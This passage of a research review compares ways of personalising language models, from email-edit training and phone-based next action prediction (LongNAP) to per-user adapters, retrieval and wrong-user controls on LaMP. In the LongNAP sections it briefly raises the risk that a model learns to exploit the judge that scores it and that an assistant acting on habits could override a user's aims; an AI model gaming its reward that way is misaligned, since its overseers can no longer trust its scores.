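The researchers tested the first two methods on email, scoring drafts by the number of word changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.51, supervised training 0.42 and preference training 0.34. When the training edits fixed only some of the problems in each draft, supervised training scored 0.45, while preference training still scored 0.34, because supervised training copies any faults the user left in, while preference training learns the direction of the user's changes.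 On summaries, however, preference training on thorough edits scored worse than no training (1.08 against 0.95).

These "users" were language models that followed lists of style preferences and edited 10,000 emails. A person editing ten drafts every working day would need about four years to do the same. The edits also changed only style. In Sam's case, changing "works" to "doesn't work" takes two word changes in an eight-word draft, or 0.25 per word. Rewriting the stiff but correct refusal in Sam's style takes ten changes in 12 words, or 0.83 per word. Training a system to minimise editing would therefore penalise the wrong decision less than the wrong style.

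Methods that keep preferences as text need far less data. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) has a model write its own version of an email, compare it with the user's and revise a list of the user's preferences. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested a similar list with real people, who each edited ten summaries for children or busy managers. Among the 30 participants in the final analysis, drafts improved significantly between the first and last summary only for the eight whose system kept such a list. Showing the model a participant's last five edits did not produce a significant improvement.

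Even that result is doubtful, because everyone in the successful group mostly deleted sentences, possibly from fatigue. The model wrote that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded no lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter. Simulated users also edited differently from people, averaging 157 tokens in their versions for children, compared with 88 for the human participants. Results such as those of Misra and colleagues may therefore not carry over to real users.

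*DoubleAgents* (2025) separates style from judgement by learning from two kinds of edits. Some edits change the assistant's plans, for example by removing two people from a list to contact. Others change the wording of emails, such as "Best regards" to "Thanks", and for these the model is prompted to ignore edits unrelated to format or style. This prevents a date that applied to one email from becoming a general rule, but it would also discard Sam's correction about Monday if Sam made it in the draft. Keeping the correction would still not be enough, because the edit contains nothing about the three people who start on Friday.

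## Predicting a person's next actions from a month of phone use

A record of a phone's screen covers much more of its owner's day than a mailbox does. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained models on such records to predict what a person will do next on a device from what they have just done, a task they call next action prediction. An assistant that could do this well might have work ready before the user asked for it. The training needs no labels from the user, because the user's actual next action is the right answer.

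### From screenshots to actions

The recordings come from the Human Screenome Project, which repeatedly captured screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues chose 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day and took 28 days of screenshots from each, recorded in March and April 2021. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use.

A pipeline called NAPsack turned the screenshots into text. On a computer, it groups clicks, scrolls and key presses into short bursts and keeps the screenshots from just before and after each burst. The phone recordings had no log of taps, so NAPsack compared the screenshots instead. It reduced each one to a 256-bit fingerprint and dropped any that differed from the one before by five bits or fewer. One of Google's Gemini models then described what the user was doing in the remaining screenshots. This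 produced descriptions of about 360,000 actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds, such as a click on a property on a map. Some of these descriptions are wrong, so the experiment's "correct" answers contain errors.

Each of the 20 people got their own model. The first two weeks of their actions (about 9,100) were used for training, the third week for choosing the best version, and the fourth for testing.

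### How LongNAP makes a prediction

The researchers' system, LongNAP, combines a searchable memory with a per-user LoRA adapter on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. It takes in the user's last 16 actions (about four minutes of phone use) and predicts the next eight (about two minutes). In the paper's example, a researcher who has been browsing aimlessly gets a notification and opens an email containing reviews of a paper they wrote.

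1. The model writes down a first guess about the situation: the user has received reviews and may revise the paper.
2. It uses this guess to search a memory of its own earlier reasoning about the same user. The search finds notes that this person puts off writing, prefers to contact collaborators on Slack, and divides work among them.
3. With these notes in the prompt, the model revises its guess. The user will probably message the coauthors to divide up the tasks and check which experiments have already run.
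4. It then predicts specific actions, such as scrolling through a page of experiment results, opening Slack and messaging the collaborators who have unfinished tasks.
5. During training, an LLM judge (Gemini 3.0 Flash) compares the prediction with what the user really did and gives it a score from 0 to 1. This score is the reward.

The model makes four attempts at each prediction, and training favours those that beat the group's average. In the simplest form of this method, attempt i has the advantage

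A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4)/4

where r_i is its reward. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.25. The last attempt has an advantage of +0.25, so training makes its reasoning and its prediction more likely, and the first has −0.15, so training makes them less likely. The reasoning behind the best attempt goes into the memory. Because the reward also covers step 1, the model learns to write guesses that work well as searches. Over time they shrank to about ten tokens, for example "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

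The search ranks notes by the words they share with the guess, then multiplies each score by e^(−0.5d), where d is the note's age in days. A note keeps 61% of its score after one day and 3% after a week. This favours recent information, but it must make weekly habits hard to find, because notes from the previous week count for so little.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning did badly

The table gives the mean scores for the fourth week. It also shows how often each method won when two of the researchers compared pairs of predictions.

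| Method | Model | Judge's score | Wins in human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 16 actions in the prompt | Qwen 7B | 0.18 | 33% |
| The same, plus retrieved past actions | Qwen 7B | 0.20 | 45% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen 7B | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Last 16 actions in the prompt | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.26 | 55% |
| The same, plus retrieved past actions | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| LongNAP | Qwen 7B | 0.38 | 79% |

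LongNAP scored highest for every one of the 20 people. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the user's next actions, raised the small model's score by only 0.03 when given two weeks of personal history. About a third of that gain came from one person, who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Fine-tuning made the predictions worse for five people. Gemini, a larger model with no training on anybody's phone use, did better than the fine-tuned model, and with retrieval it did better for all 20 people.

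One reason is that many useful facts appear on the screen only once. Suppose a user's calendar shows on Monday that they have a dentist's appointment at 2 p.m. on Thursday. Ordinary fine-tuning uses that screen only to predict the next two minutes, in which the user perhaps closes the calendar. The training doesn't reward the model for remembering the appointment until Thursday, and a single example changes the weights very little. If an appointment first appears in the test week, the model is never trained on it. A searchable memory can supply the fact as soon as the system has stored it. *Latent learning* (2025) compares this problem to old experiments in which rats in a maze seemed to learn things they had no use for yet. It argues that recalling specific past experiences allows more flexible use of them than learning through weights alone.

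Memory explains only part of LongNAP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning. Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the system and retested it on five people. The full version averaged 0.38, compared with 0.32 without the memory search, 0.30 without the written reasoning, and 0.20 for ordinary fine-tuning. About two-thirds of the lead therefore remained without the memory search. Much of that remainder probably comes from the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning has to match one particular sequence of words, while LongNAP gets partial credit for a prediction that is roughly right. HumanLM, which also learned from a judge's scores instead of copying text, had a similar advantage over imitation when it predicted people's opinions.

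### Checking the judge

The same judge provided the rewards during LongNAP's training and the scores in the test, which weakens the comparison. LongNAP could have learned which features this judge scores highly, such as a certain level of detail, as well as what the user does. The other methods were not trained on this judge's rewards.

The human comparisons in the table help to rule out the possibility that LongNAP's lead is just a quirk of the judge. In each comparison, two of the researchers saw predictions from two methods alongside what the user actually did, and chose the better match. They made 300 comparisons, about 100 for each method. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning came last, behind even the untrained version of the same model, so it looks worse here than in the judge's scores.

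But the comparisons only show which of two predictions was closer, and both could be poor. The system's developers rated the predictions, not the phones' owners. Shaikh and colleagues warn that longer training could still teach the model to exploit the judge. In a stricter test, outsiders would try to distinguish predicted actions from real ones, as *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) did for written responses with 360 participants.

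### How predictable people are

A score of 0.5 means roughly that the predicted and real sequences contain the same actions, with some details or the order wrong. LongNAP reached this score in 17.1% of cases. When the researchers drew 20 predictions for each case, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases. They also used the similarity of the 20 predictions to measure confidence. In the most confident tenth of cases, the success rate was 25.9%, so an assistant that acted only on those would still be wrong about three times out of four.

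Some of these failures would matter little in practice. In one case, the user clicked on eight properties on a map. The model predicted that they would browse listings on a property site and adjust the price filter, and the judge gave it 0.20. That prediction would have been enough for an assistant to help with house-hunting. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* comes closer to measuring usefulness, by calculating the percentage of manual steps that a user avoids by accepting predictions.

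The results also varied from person to person. LongNAP's scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. The person who filled in surveys had one of the two highest scores, but Gemini already scored 0.42 for them, so training added little. For someone who looked at houses during the day and switched between social media apps at night, training raised the score from 0.24 to 0.39. A high score can therefore result from a person's repetitive day, so it is weak evidence by itself of how much the model has learned about them.

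Simple guesses can do well on repetitive activity. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) predicted the next action in 61 first-person videos, using only the current action and how often one action had followed another. Its model was right 73.9% of the time for programming and 13.6% for cooking. It averaged 37.5% over all the videos, almost the same as the 37.6% scored by always guessing the most common action so far. Merging labels that meant the same thing put the model slightly ahead, at 48.5% against 46.5%. Shaikh and colleagues did not compare LongNAP with a simple rule such as "the user will carry on with what they are doing", so it is unclear how close such a rule would come to LongNAP's score of 0.38.

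*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a baseline that repeats the last action. A volunteer wore camera glasses for about 800 hours over 126 days, and the models predicted what the volunteer would do next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the baseline scored 0.21 and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 0.38. For the next ten actions, the baseline scored 0.14 and the best model scored 0.20. These gaps overstate the models' advantage, because each model had three guesses and only its best one counted.

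In the same study, the volunteer tried to predict their own next action on 24 of the test cases and scored between 0.34 and 0.37, about as well as the strongest models. Four other people averaged 0.28. If this holds more generally, many predictions fail because people's next few minutes are unsettled, and more training would not fix those failures.

Meng and colleagues gave one model between one and about 30,000 past events, and most of the improvement came from the first 100. Similarly, retrieved past actions improved Gemini's score by only 0.01 in the phone experiment. *PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that language models have trouble finding patterns in long behavioural histories. LongNAP gets more from its records because it is trained in what to look for, and because its memory holds conclusions about the user as well as the raw events.

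### People the model has not seen

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a single LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others. The model could search each new person's memory, but it had not been trained on their data. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with retrieval, and it tied with Gemini on two of the five people. Personal models had scored 0.38 for the same five. This suggests that weights trained on one person capture something about that person, though the researchers think training on more people might narrow the gap.

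A wrong-user control, such as testing one person's model on another person's phone, would give clearer evidence. Balepur and colleagues made a similar comparison with their computer scientists. GPT-5 better predicted which actions a participant would want from a research assistant when its prompt contained that person's past choices than when it contained the same number of choices drawn from all participants. Including only how often the person said yes also helped less, so the content of the choices mattered.

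### Habits and aims

Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening for 6.30 so that they can go running, and snoozes it four mornings out of five. The most accurate prediction is that they will snooze it, and LongNAP's training would reward that prediction. An assistant that acted on it would snooze the alarm for them every morning, including the one morning a week when they would have got up to run. Setting the alarm is evidence of what they want, but next action prediction treats setting it and snoozing it as equally good examples of what they do.

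Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. The concern is practical because they have also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that operates the computer. Another demonstration, PowerNAP, keeps training on new actions as the user works. If someone combined the two without marking which actions were the assistant's, its snoozes would be recorded as the user's own, and the next prediction would be even more confident. According to *Proactive Computing* (2026), a system has to determine whether stepping in is useful and acceptable, as well as what is likely to happen.

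One remedy is to infer the aims behind the behaviour and let the user correct them. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that does this from screenshots. It groups small actions into larger activities and then into long-term goals. The user can rewrite, move, merge or delete its inferences, and later rounds must be consistent with those corrections. Before Tempo starts, the user answers 12 questions about their circumstances, because the same behaviour can serve different goals. For example, someone researching a move to another city may want a stable home for their family or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong, and more screenshots may never show which.

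Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its goals from −3 to +3, giving them an average of 1.25 for accuracy. They also rated whether each set of goals reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do. Goals that a model inferred directly from the observations scored 0.07, while those from the full system scored 0.57, which is higher but still only slightly positive. The background questions sometimes misled the system, and one participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." The study did not test whether knowing the goals led to better help.

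Asking people what they want also has limits. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI to draft something, but their choices depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on their stated reasons did worse than systems that ignored those reasons. However, these choices were about when to accept help, which makes them direct evidence of what someone wants from an assistant and a different kind of behaviour from a habit such as snoozing.

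*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence in Coco, an assistant that watches the screen and offers help without being asked. Coco learns from whether the user accepts or dismisses its suggestions. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. If it learned only from responses to its suggestions, it could avoid rejection by offering help less often.

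Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored its timing with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of suggestions the user liked, b the number they rejected, and c the number of times they had to ask for help because Coco had offered none. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people got no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received some by the end. There was no comparison group. The real figures are also probably lower, because c excludes occasions when someone wanted help but did not ask.

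Learning from accepted help is safer than learning from habits, because the user has at least agreed to each suggestion. It does not solve the problem of the alarm, however, because the would-be runner might gladly accept an offer to snooze at 6.30 in the morning. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns, and recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what the system has learned. The most useful control for the runner might be a rule that they set the evening before and that the assistant cannot change in response to what they do in the morning.

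### Where the recordings go

A month of screenshots can include bank accounts, private messages and medical details, along with the words and pictures of people who never agreed to take part. Shaikh and colleagues kept the data on servers approved for sensitive information and used Gemini through a private arrangement with Google. They recognise that an individual user could hardly take the same precautions. They also expect people to share more with such a system than their stated views on privacy suggest, because recording is effortless and the benefits are attractive. They consider this a reason to be wary of running it as a central service.

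They would prefer to do the work on the user's own device as models come to need less computing power. Failing that, a small local model could remove private details before anything leaves the device, or a relay could prevent the provider from linking one request to another. Another option is to train the shared weights on other people's data and keep each user's memory on that user's device. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the model scored 0.26 instead of 0.38, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this option would lose.

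Training LongNAP is still far beyond a home computer, and the researchers used eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Coco's less demanding design can already run locally. It used a nine-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, and adapted to each person by rewriting its own instructions instead of its weights. The screenshots and the memory built from them stayed on participants' machines, and the researchers collected only counts of the suggestions that people liked, rejected or had to ask for.

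## Separate model weights for each user, compared with retrieval

LongNAP trained a separate adapter for each user, while Coco kept the same weights for everyone and rewrote its instructions. To compare such approaches fairly, researchers have to run them on the same people's records. Most use a benchmark called LaMP (Language Model Personalization), which *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes as the standard testbed for personalising through the prompt. In each task, a model receives one person's past choices or writings and has to predict something new from the same person. The tasks include choosing which paper a scientist will cite, sorting news articles into categories, predicting a product review's star rating, and writing headlines, paper titles and tweets. LaMP also has an email task, but researchers usually leave it out because the emails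 are private, so none of the LaMP scores below cover email.

In the movie-tagging task, the model reads a description of a film and predicts which of 15 tags a particular user gave it. *ClusterRAG* (2026) lists all the tags, which include "based on a book", "twist ending", "dark comedy" and "violence". At least three tags would fit a bloody crime comedy adapted from a novel. The model can't tell from the description alone which one a given user would choose, but the user's earlier tags might make that clear.

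### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced OPPU, short for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of methods that includes LoRA. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on other people's examples to teach it the task and the possible answers. They then froze that model and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each user's history. If the history pairs inputs with the user's answers, the adapter learns to reproduce the answers, much as Panza learned to reproduce emails. If the history contains only text, such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next token.

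Each task was tested on the 100 users with the longest histories. On movie tagging, the model without personalisation was right 47.8% of the time. A personal adapter raised this to 60.0%, retrieving four past films raised it to 62.2%, and using both raised it to 64.5%. Retrieval with the best-performing number of records did better than the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks, while the adapter did better on paper titles and star ratings. Combining the two did better than either alone on every task except ratings, where adding retrieved reviews made the adapter's predictions worse.

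In one example from Tan and colleagues, an adapter picked up a habit that retrieval missed. A user often chose the tag "based on a book". Retrieval found a few of the user's past films, but none closely matched the new one, and the model gave the wrong tag. The adapter, trained on the whole history, gave the right one. Tan and colleagues also tested both methods with each user's history restricted to the 100 records least similar to the current request. When the task was generating paper titles, retrieval's score for words shared with the real title fell from 0.505 to 0.475, about the same as with no personalisation (0.476). The adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493, so it kept some of its advantage over no personalisation.

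### Generating an adapter from a profile

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* reports that training one adapter took about 20 seconds. At that rate, training adapters for a million people would take nearly eight months on the same hardware, and each adapter needs more training as its user's habits change. The paper's alternative, Profile-to-PEFT, uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the adapter.

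The base model first writes a summary of the user's history, and the system adds two past records that resemble the current request. An embedding model turns this text into an embedding e. For each place in the base model that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork then computes

(A, B) = f(e, m, l)

where A and B are the two thin LoRA matrices, m identifies the kind of weight matrix and l identifies the layer. To train f, the researchers generated an adapter from each person's earlier records, measured how well the adapted model predicted that person's later answers, and adjusted f to reduce the error. The variety of people in the training data mattered more than their number. Adding more users of the same kinds made almost no difference, while adding new kinds of users steadily improved the results.

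Training the hypernetwork takes about seven and a half hours, after which it produces an adapter in 0.57 seconds. This saves time overall once a service has more than about 1,450 users. The method is partly a form of retrieval, because it finds records for each request, but it converts them into adapter weights instead of placing them in the prompt.

### Adapting at the time of use

*ProTTT* does train on each user's history, but only briefly. The technique is called test-time training, because the model's weights change after it has been deployed. The system splits the history into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens and makes one update per chunk:

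φ ← φ − η∇L(chunk)

Here φ denotes the adapter's weights, L is the error in predicting the next token of the user's own text, and η is the step size. When new records arrive, the system can update the weights again without reprocessing the old ones.

So few updates would normally teach a model little about a person, so the developers look for a good starting value of φ. They train the adapter on someone's history, then have the model write a profile of that person without the history in the prompt. They compare the result with a reference profile and adjust the starting value so that the same brief training would produce a better profile. On LaMP's rating task, brief training from a starting point learned without profiles gave an average error of 2.48 stars, worse than the unmodified model's 2.10. With the profile-based starting point, the error was 0.77.

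Training a model on one user's records can damage its other abilities. After ProTTT processed 100 of a user's records, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 47.4% to 43.2%. With an ordinary per-user LoRA adapter, the score fell to 39.7%, and 74% of the model's replies to everyday prompts ran until they hit the length limit. Reducing the strength of ProTTT's adapter by a quarter limited the loss on MMLU to 1.7 points. These figures come from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to damage. Retrieval avoids the problem because it doesn't change the weights.

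### Combining shared components

Sui and colleagues built the system that shares weights between users most extensively. They first found that adapters trained separately for different people overlapped heavily. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, depending on the task, compared with 0.8% for 32 random directions.

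Their system, LINEUP, therefore stores 32 small shared adapters, called factors. A user's history narrows these down to a set of candidates, and the current request determines which four to use and how strongly:

ΔW = w_1F_1 + w_2F_2 + w_3F_3 + w_4F_4

Two requests from the same person can use different weights. The model then makes a final correction to its internal state, using eight numbers fitted to that user.

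Nearly all the benefit comes from choosing the right shared factors. On movie tagging, the factors alone scored 63.4%, and the correction step raised this to 64.5%. Choosing candidates at random, instead of by the user's history, cut the score to 49.7%. Ignoring the current request gave 58.5%.

The eight numbers take up 16 bytes per user, compared with 8.4 megabytes for the private adapter in the same study. For 1,024 users, including shared components, the total is 151 megabytes for LINEUP and 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. LINEUP also works well with short histories. With a single past record, it sorted 80.6% of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3% for a private adapter trained on one record.

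### The scores side by side

Three studies tested several of these methods on the same data. Sui and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* used Qwen2.5-7B, and *ProTTT* used Qwen3-0.6B. The models and test users differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a column. Rating error is the average gap, in stars, between the predicted and real ratings, so lower is better.

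| Method | Movie tags, Llama-2-7B | Movie tags, Qwen2.5-7B | Rating error, Llama-2-7B | Rating error, Qwen2.5-7B | Rating error, Qwen3-0.6B | Cost of adding a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 34.5% | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.10 | None |
| Trained on the task, no history | 47.0% | 38.6% | 0.22 | 0.40 | – | None |
| Retrieval | 55.2% | 35.1% | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.76 | No training; stores the records |
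| Full history in the prompt | – | 41.3% | – | 0.34 | 0.89 | No training; stores the records |
| One adapter per user | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.80 | About 20 s of training; 8.4 MB |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 44.2% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.57 s, after 7.5 hours of shared training |
| ProTTT | – | – | – | – | 0.77 | 2.8 s of training on the 0.6B model |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | – | 0.15 | – | – | Brief fitting; 16 bytes, plus about 151 MB shared by all |

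Much of the improvement over the original models comes from training on the task rather than from personalisation. Training Llama-2-7B on the rating task, with no user history, cut its error from 1.34 to 0.22 stars, and the best personal method cut it by only another 0.07. Sui and colleagues used retrieval with a task-trained model, but the other two studies used it with the original model. The Qwen columns therefore make retrieval and full history look worse, compared with trained weights, than they would if every method had task training. For example, on movie tags with Qwen2.5-7B, task training alone accounts for 4.1 of the 9.7 points by which Profile-to-PEFT beats the original model.

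The rankings also change with the base model. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Profile-to-PEFT beat private adapters on four of six tasks, whereas private adapters won five of six in Sui and colleagues' tests. Adding retrieval to a private adapter lowered its movie-tagging score from 67.9% to 54.2%, although Tan and colleagues found that the same combination helped. Cao and colleagues' own method stores a short list of learned vectors for each user and places them before the prompt. It scored 75.1% with 130 times fewer personal parameters than a private adapter. But new methods tend to score highest in the papers that introduce them, where researchers have a strong incentive to tune them well, so small leads deserve little weight.

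### Where each approach wins

Private adapters do best at predicting star ratings. They beat retrieval in all four studies that compared the two on this task with models of seven or eight billion parameters, and lost only on the much smaller model in *ProTTT*, by a narrow margin. A likely reason is that reviewers tend to be generous or harsh across all products, so even their reviews of quite different products are useful evidence.

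Which approach is better also depends on the user. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, point out that earlier comparisons, which often favoured retrieval, averaged over everyone. They grouped users by how concentrated their histories were. In its basic form, their measure is the average cosine similarity between a user's records v_j and the record v_c at the densest point of the history:

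concentration = (1/n) Σ cos(v_j, v_c)

For people with scattered histories, retrieval clearly beat a private adapter, and adding an adapter to retrieval made results worse. The adapter matched retrieval for people with concentrated histories.

Yang and colleagues therefore train the adapter on the dense core of a user's history and keep the remaining records for retrieval. If a new request is close enough to the core, the assistant uses the adapter alone. An office manager's assistant might use the adapter for the weekly supplier emails and retrieval for a letter from the landlord. This method cut response times by 14–47% compared with the most accurate alternative, because retrieved text takes time to process. Adding four retrieved records to an adapter more than doubled its response time.

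Putting the full history in the prompt is slower still, taking 462 milliseconds per answer with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36 for a private adapter. But it is a strong baseline for anyone whose history is short enough, and it beat retrieval on six of the seven LaMP tasks in that study. Retrieval remains useful when a few records contain what the model needs. In a test of recommendations that fit a user's preferences, *ProTTT* reports 49.1% for retrieval and 32.7% for its own method. Better selection can also improve retrieval. Liu and colleagues choose how many records to include and favour those that help more than similar records from other people, which raised movie-tagging accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B from 50.2% to 53.9%.

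Adapters have another drawback that these scores don't reflect. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, and companies replace their models often. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple replaced its on-device model at least three times in about a year. The researchers studied 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. When an upgrade made the personal adapters unusable, switching to a general adapter for the new model lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. After a milder update, the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

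Retraining would fix this, but only if the phone had kept all the user's past choices. Chen and colleagues instead have the old personal model predict tags for stored film descriptions, then train a new adapter to match its predictions. The result was within 1.7 points of full retraining. On a OnePlus 15 phone, one such transfer took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. A retrieval system needs neither retraining nor a transfer, since a new model can read the same records.

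### The person or the topic

A user's history can improve a model's score just by providing examples of the task or showing which topics are likely to come up. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects using LaMP's news task, in which a model sorts articles into 15 categories. The test contained 1,605 articles from 323 users.

Their system turns six items from a user's history into embeddings, compresses these into eight vectors, and feeds the vectors to Qwen2.5-3B, whose own weights stay fixed. All users share the compression network, so the design is closer to Profile-to-PEFT than to private adapters. The researchers trained the system three times and then changed only the history it received. They also trained a separate version that received no history.

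| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles, with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The usual wrong-user control compares the user's own history with a random user's, which here gives a gap of 10.1 points. This gap overstates the benefit of personalisation, because a random user's history is usually about different topics and can mislead the model. If the new article is headlined "Parliament debates a new budget", a history full of politics points towards the right category, while one full of recipes points away from it. The random history scored 7.9 points below the model that had never used history, so most of the gap comes from the harm done by a misleading history and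 only 2.3 points come from the benefit of the right one.

Romanova and colleagues confirmed that topic mattered by removing the articles and leaving only their six category labels. The gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. When they assembled a history from other people's articles, matching the categories and the text as closely as possible, the user's own history was only 0.9 points better. The topics someone deals with are useful personal information, but a short list of them could supply most of this benefit without any record of the person's judgement. In Mukherjee and Jiang's email results, most of the gain also came from the kind of mail people received.

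Removing the history only for the test is misleading for another reason. The model was trained with a history and relies on it, so its accuracy drops to 74.5% without one, which makes the history seem to add 4.8 points. A model trained without history learns to use more of the information in the article itself and reaches 77.1%. Measured against that model, the history adds 2.3 points, less than half as much.

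The same caution applies to *ProTTT*, in which the rating error fell from 1.35 stars to 0.77 once the adapter had seen the user's history. The starting point was designed for further training, so some of that difference may come from testing it before that training. Comparing Profile-to-PEFT with and without a user profile should likewise make its gain look too large. Yet in the same study, removing all user information barely changed Profile-to-PEFT's rating error (from 1.22 to 1.24) or its score at predicting which arguments would persuade someone (from 0.570 to 0.571). In that setting, at least, Profile-to-PEFT seems to have learned the task and very little about individuals.

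### People the model was not trained on

The main news test used later articles, but nearly all of the people who wrote them had also appeared in the training data. The model could therefore have learned to recognise a user from their history and recall which categories they usually needed. To check this, Romanova and colleagues divided the 323 users into two groups, trained models on each group separately, and tested them on both.

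For users in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. This result is inconclusive, since it is consistent with no advantage and with a modest one of about two points, but it makes a large advantage unlikely under these conditions. Using a random user's history still lowered performance for new users by 7.9 points, so a study that used only the random swap would have reported strong personalisation for them too.

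Another experiment shows how a model might benefit from recognising users. The researchers trained the model with each person's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. It scored 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories. When they gave it the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have used the wrong history to identify each person, or it may have learned from the topics that the two people shared. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

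Recognition is less of a concern for a private adapter, because its owner is always in the training data and its purpose is to remember what that person did. The result for new users matters more for shared systems such as Profile-to-PEFT and LINEUP, which have to work for people who were not in the training data. Sui and colleagues ran a related check on new users. They used each person's history to calculate changes to the model's internal state. These changes were closer to the ones needed for that person's later requests than changes calculated from a random user's history or from a history with matching labels. This is evidence of a personal signal, but it does not show how many points of accuracy the signal adds.

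### How far the wrong-user result goes

The main weakness of the news study is that the model was given only six items from each history. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the average user had about 220 past news articles. Six articles can show someone's usual subjects, but little about their finer habits. The models were also small, with three billion parameters in the main test and half a billion in a second one, and larger models may extract more from the same records.

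The study also cannot show which users benefit, because with about five test articles per person, individual results are mostly noise. A tenth of the users appeared to account for about half of the gap between own and random histories, but the gap looked almost as concentrated in simulated data where user identity made no difference.

A small trial on movie tagging, where personal taste should matter more, gave no clearer sign of personalisation. For new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with no history. Any history helped, regardless of whose it was. This was a single training run, again with six items per person, and it had no comparison model trained without history. The result does not contradict the 12 to 15 points that Chen and colleagues' users lost without their adapters, because those adapters had learned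 from dozens of each person's own tags. On four other LaMP tasks, including ratings, a user's own history and a random user's gave nearly identical scores. Private adapters do well on ratings, so six compressed reviews may be too few.

Sorting news may also need little personal knowledge. An article about a parliamentary budget belongs under politics for any user, which is why a model with no history already gets 77% right. Deciding whether an email needs a reply is much more personal, and Lucca's two outside labellers hardly agreed with him. A wrong-user control on that decision, with hundreds of past emails per person and histories matched by topic, would be a much better test of whether a model can learn someone's judgement.

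## Using past conversations: a study with human judges

Benchmarks such as LaMP measure how well a model predicts a person's tags, ratings or wording, not whether people prefer a personalised assistant's answers. For a chatbot, the behavioural history is mostly the user's past conversations. A common design turns these into a list of short facts, such as "is a Java developer" or "prefers bullet points", and puts some of them in the prompt when the user asks something new.

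Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divided this process into three steps and had people check each one. The assistant has to extract facts about the user, choose the ones that matter for a new request, and use them to write a better answer. The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B) and two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

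The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT. The researchers treated all chats from one internet address as one user's, so some "users" may be several people who share a connection. The judges were three paid annotators from the recruitment site Prolific, not the users themselves. So they could judge whether a fact was a reasonable reading of a conversation and which answer seemed to suit a user, but they couldn't tell whether the fact was true or which answer the user would have liked.

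### Extracting facts about the user

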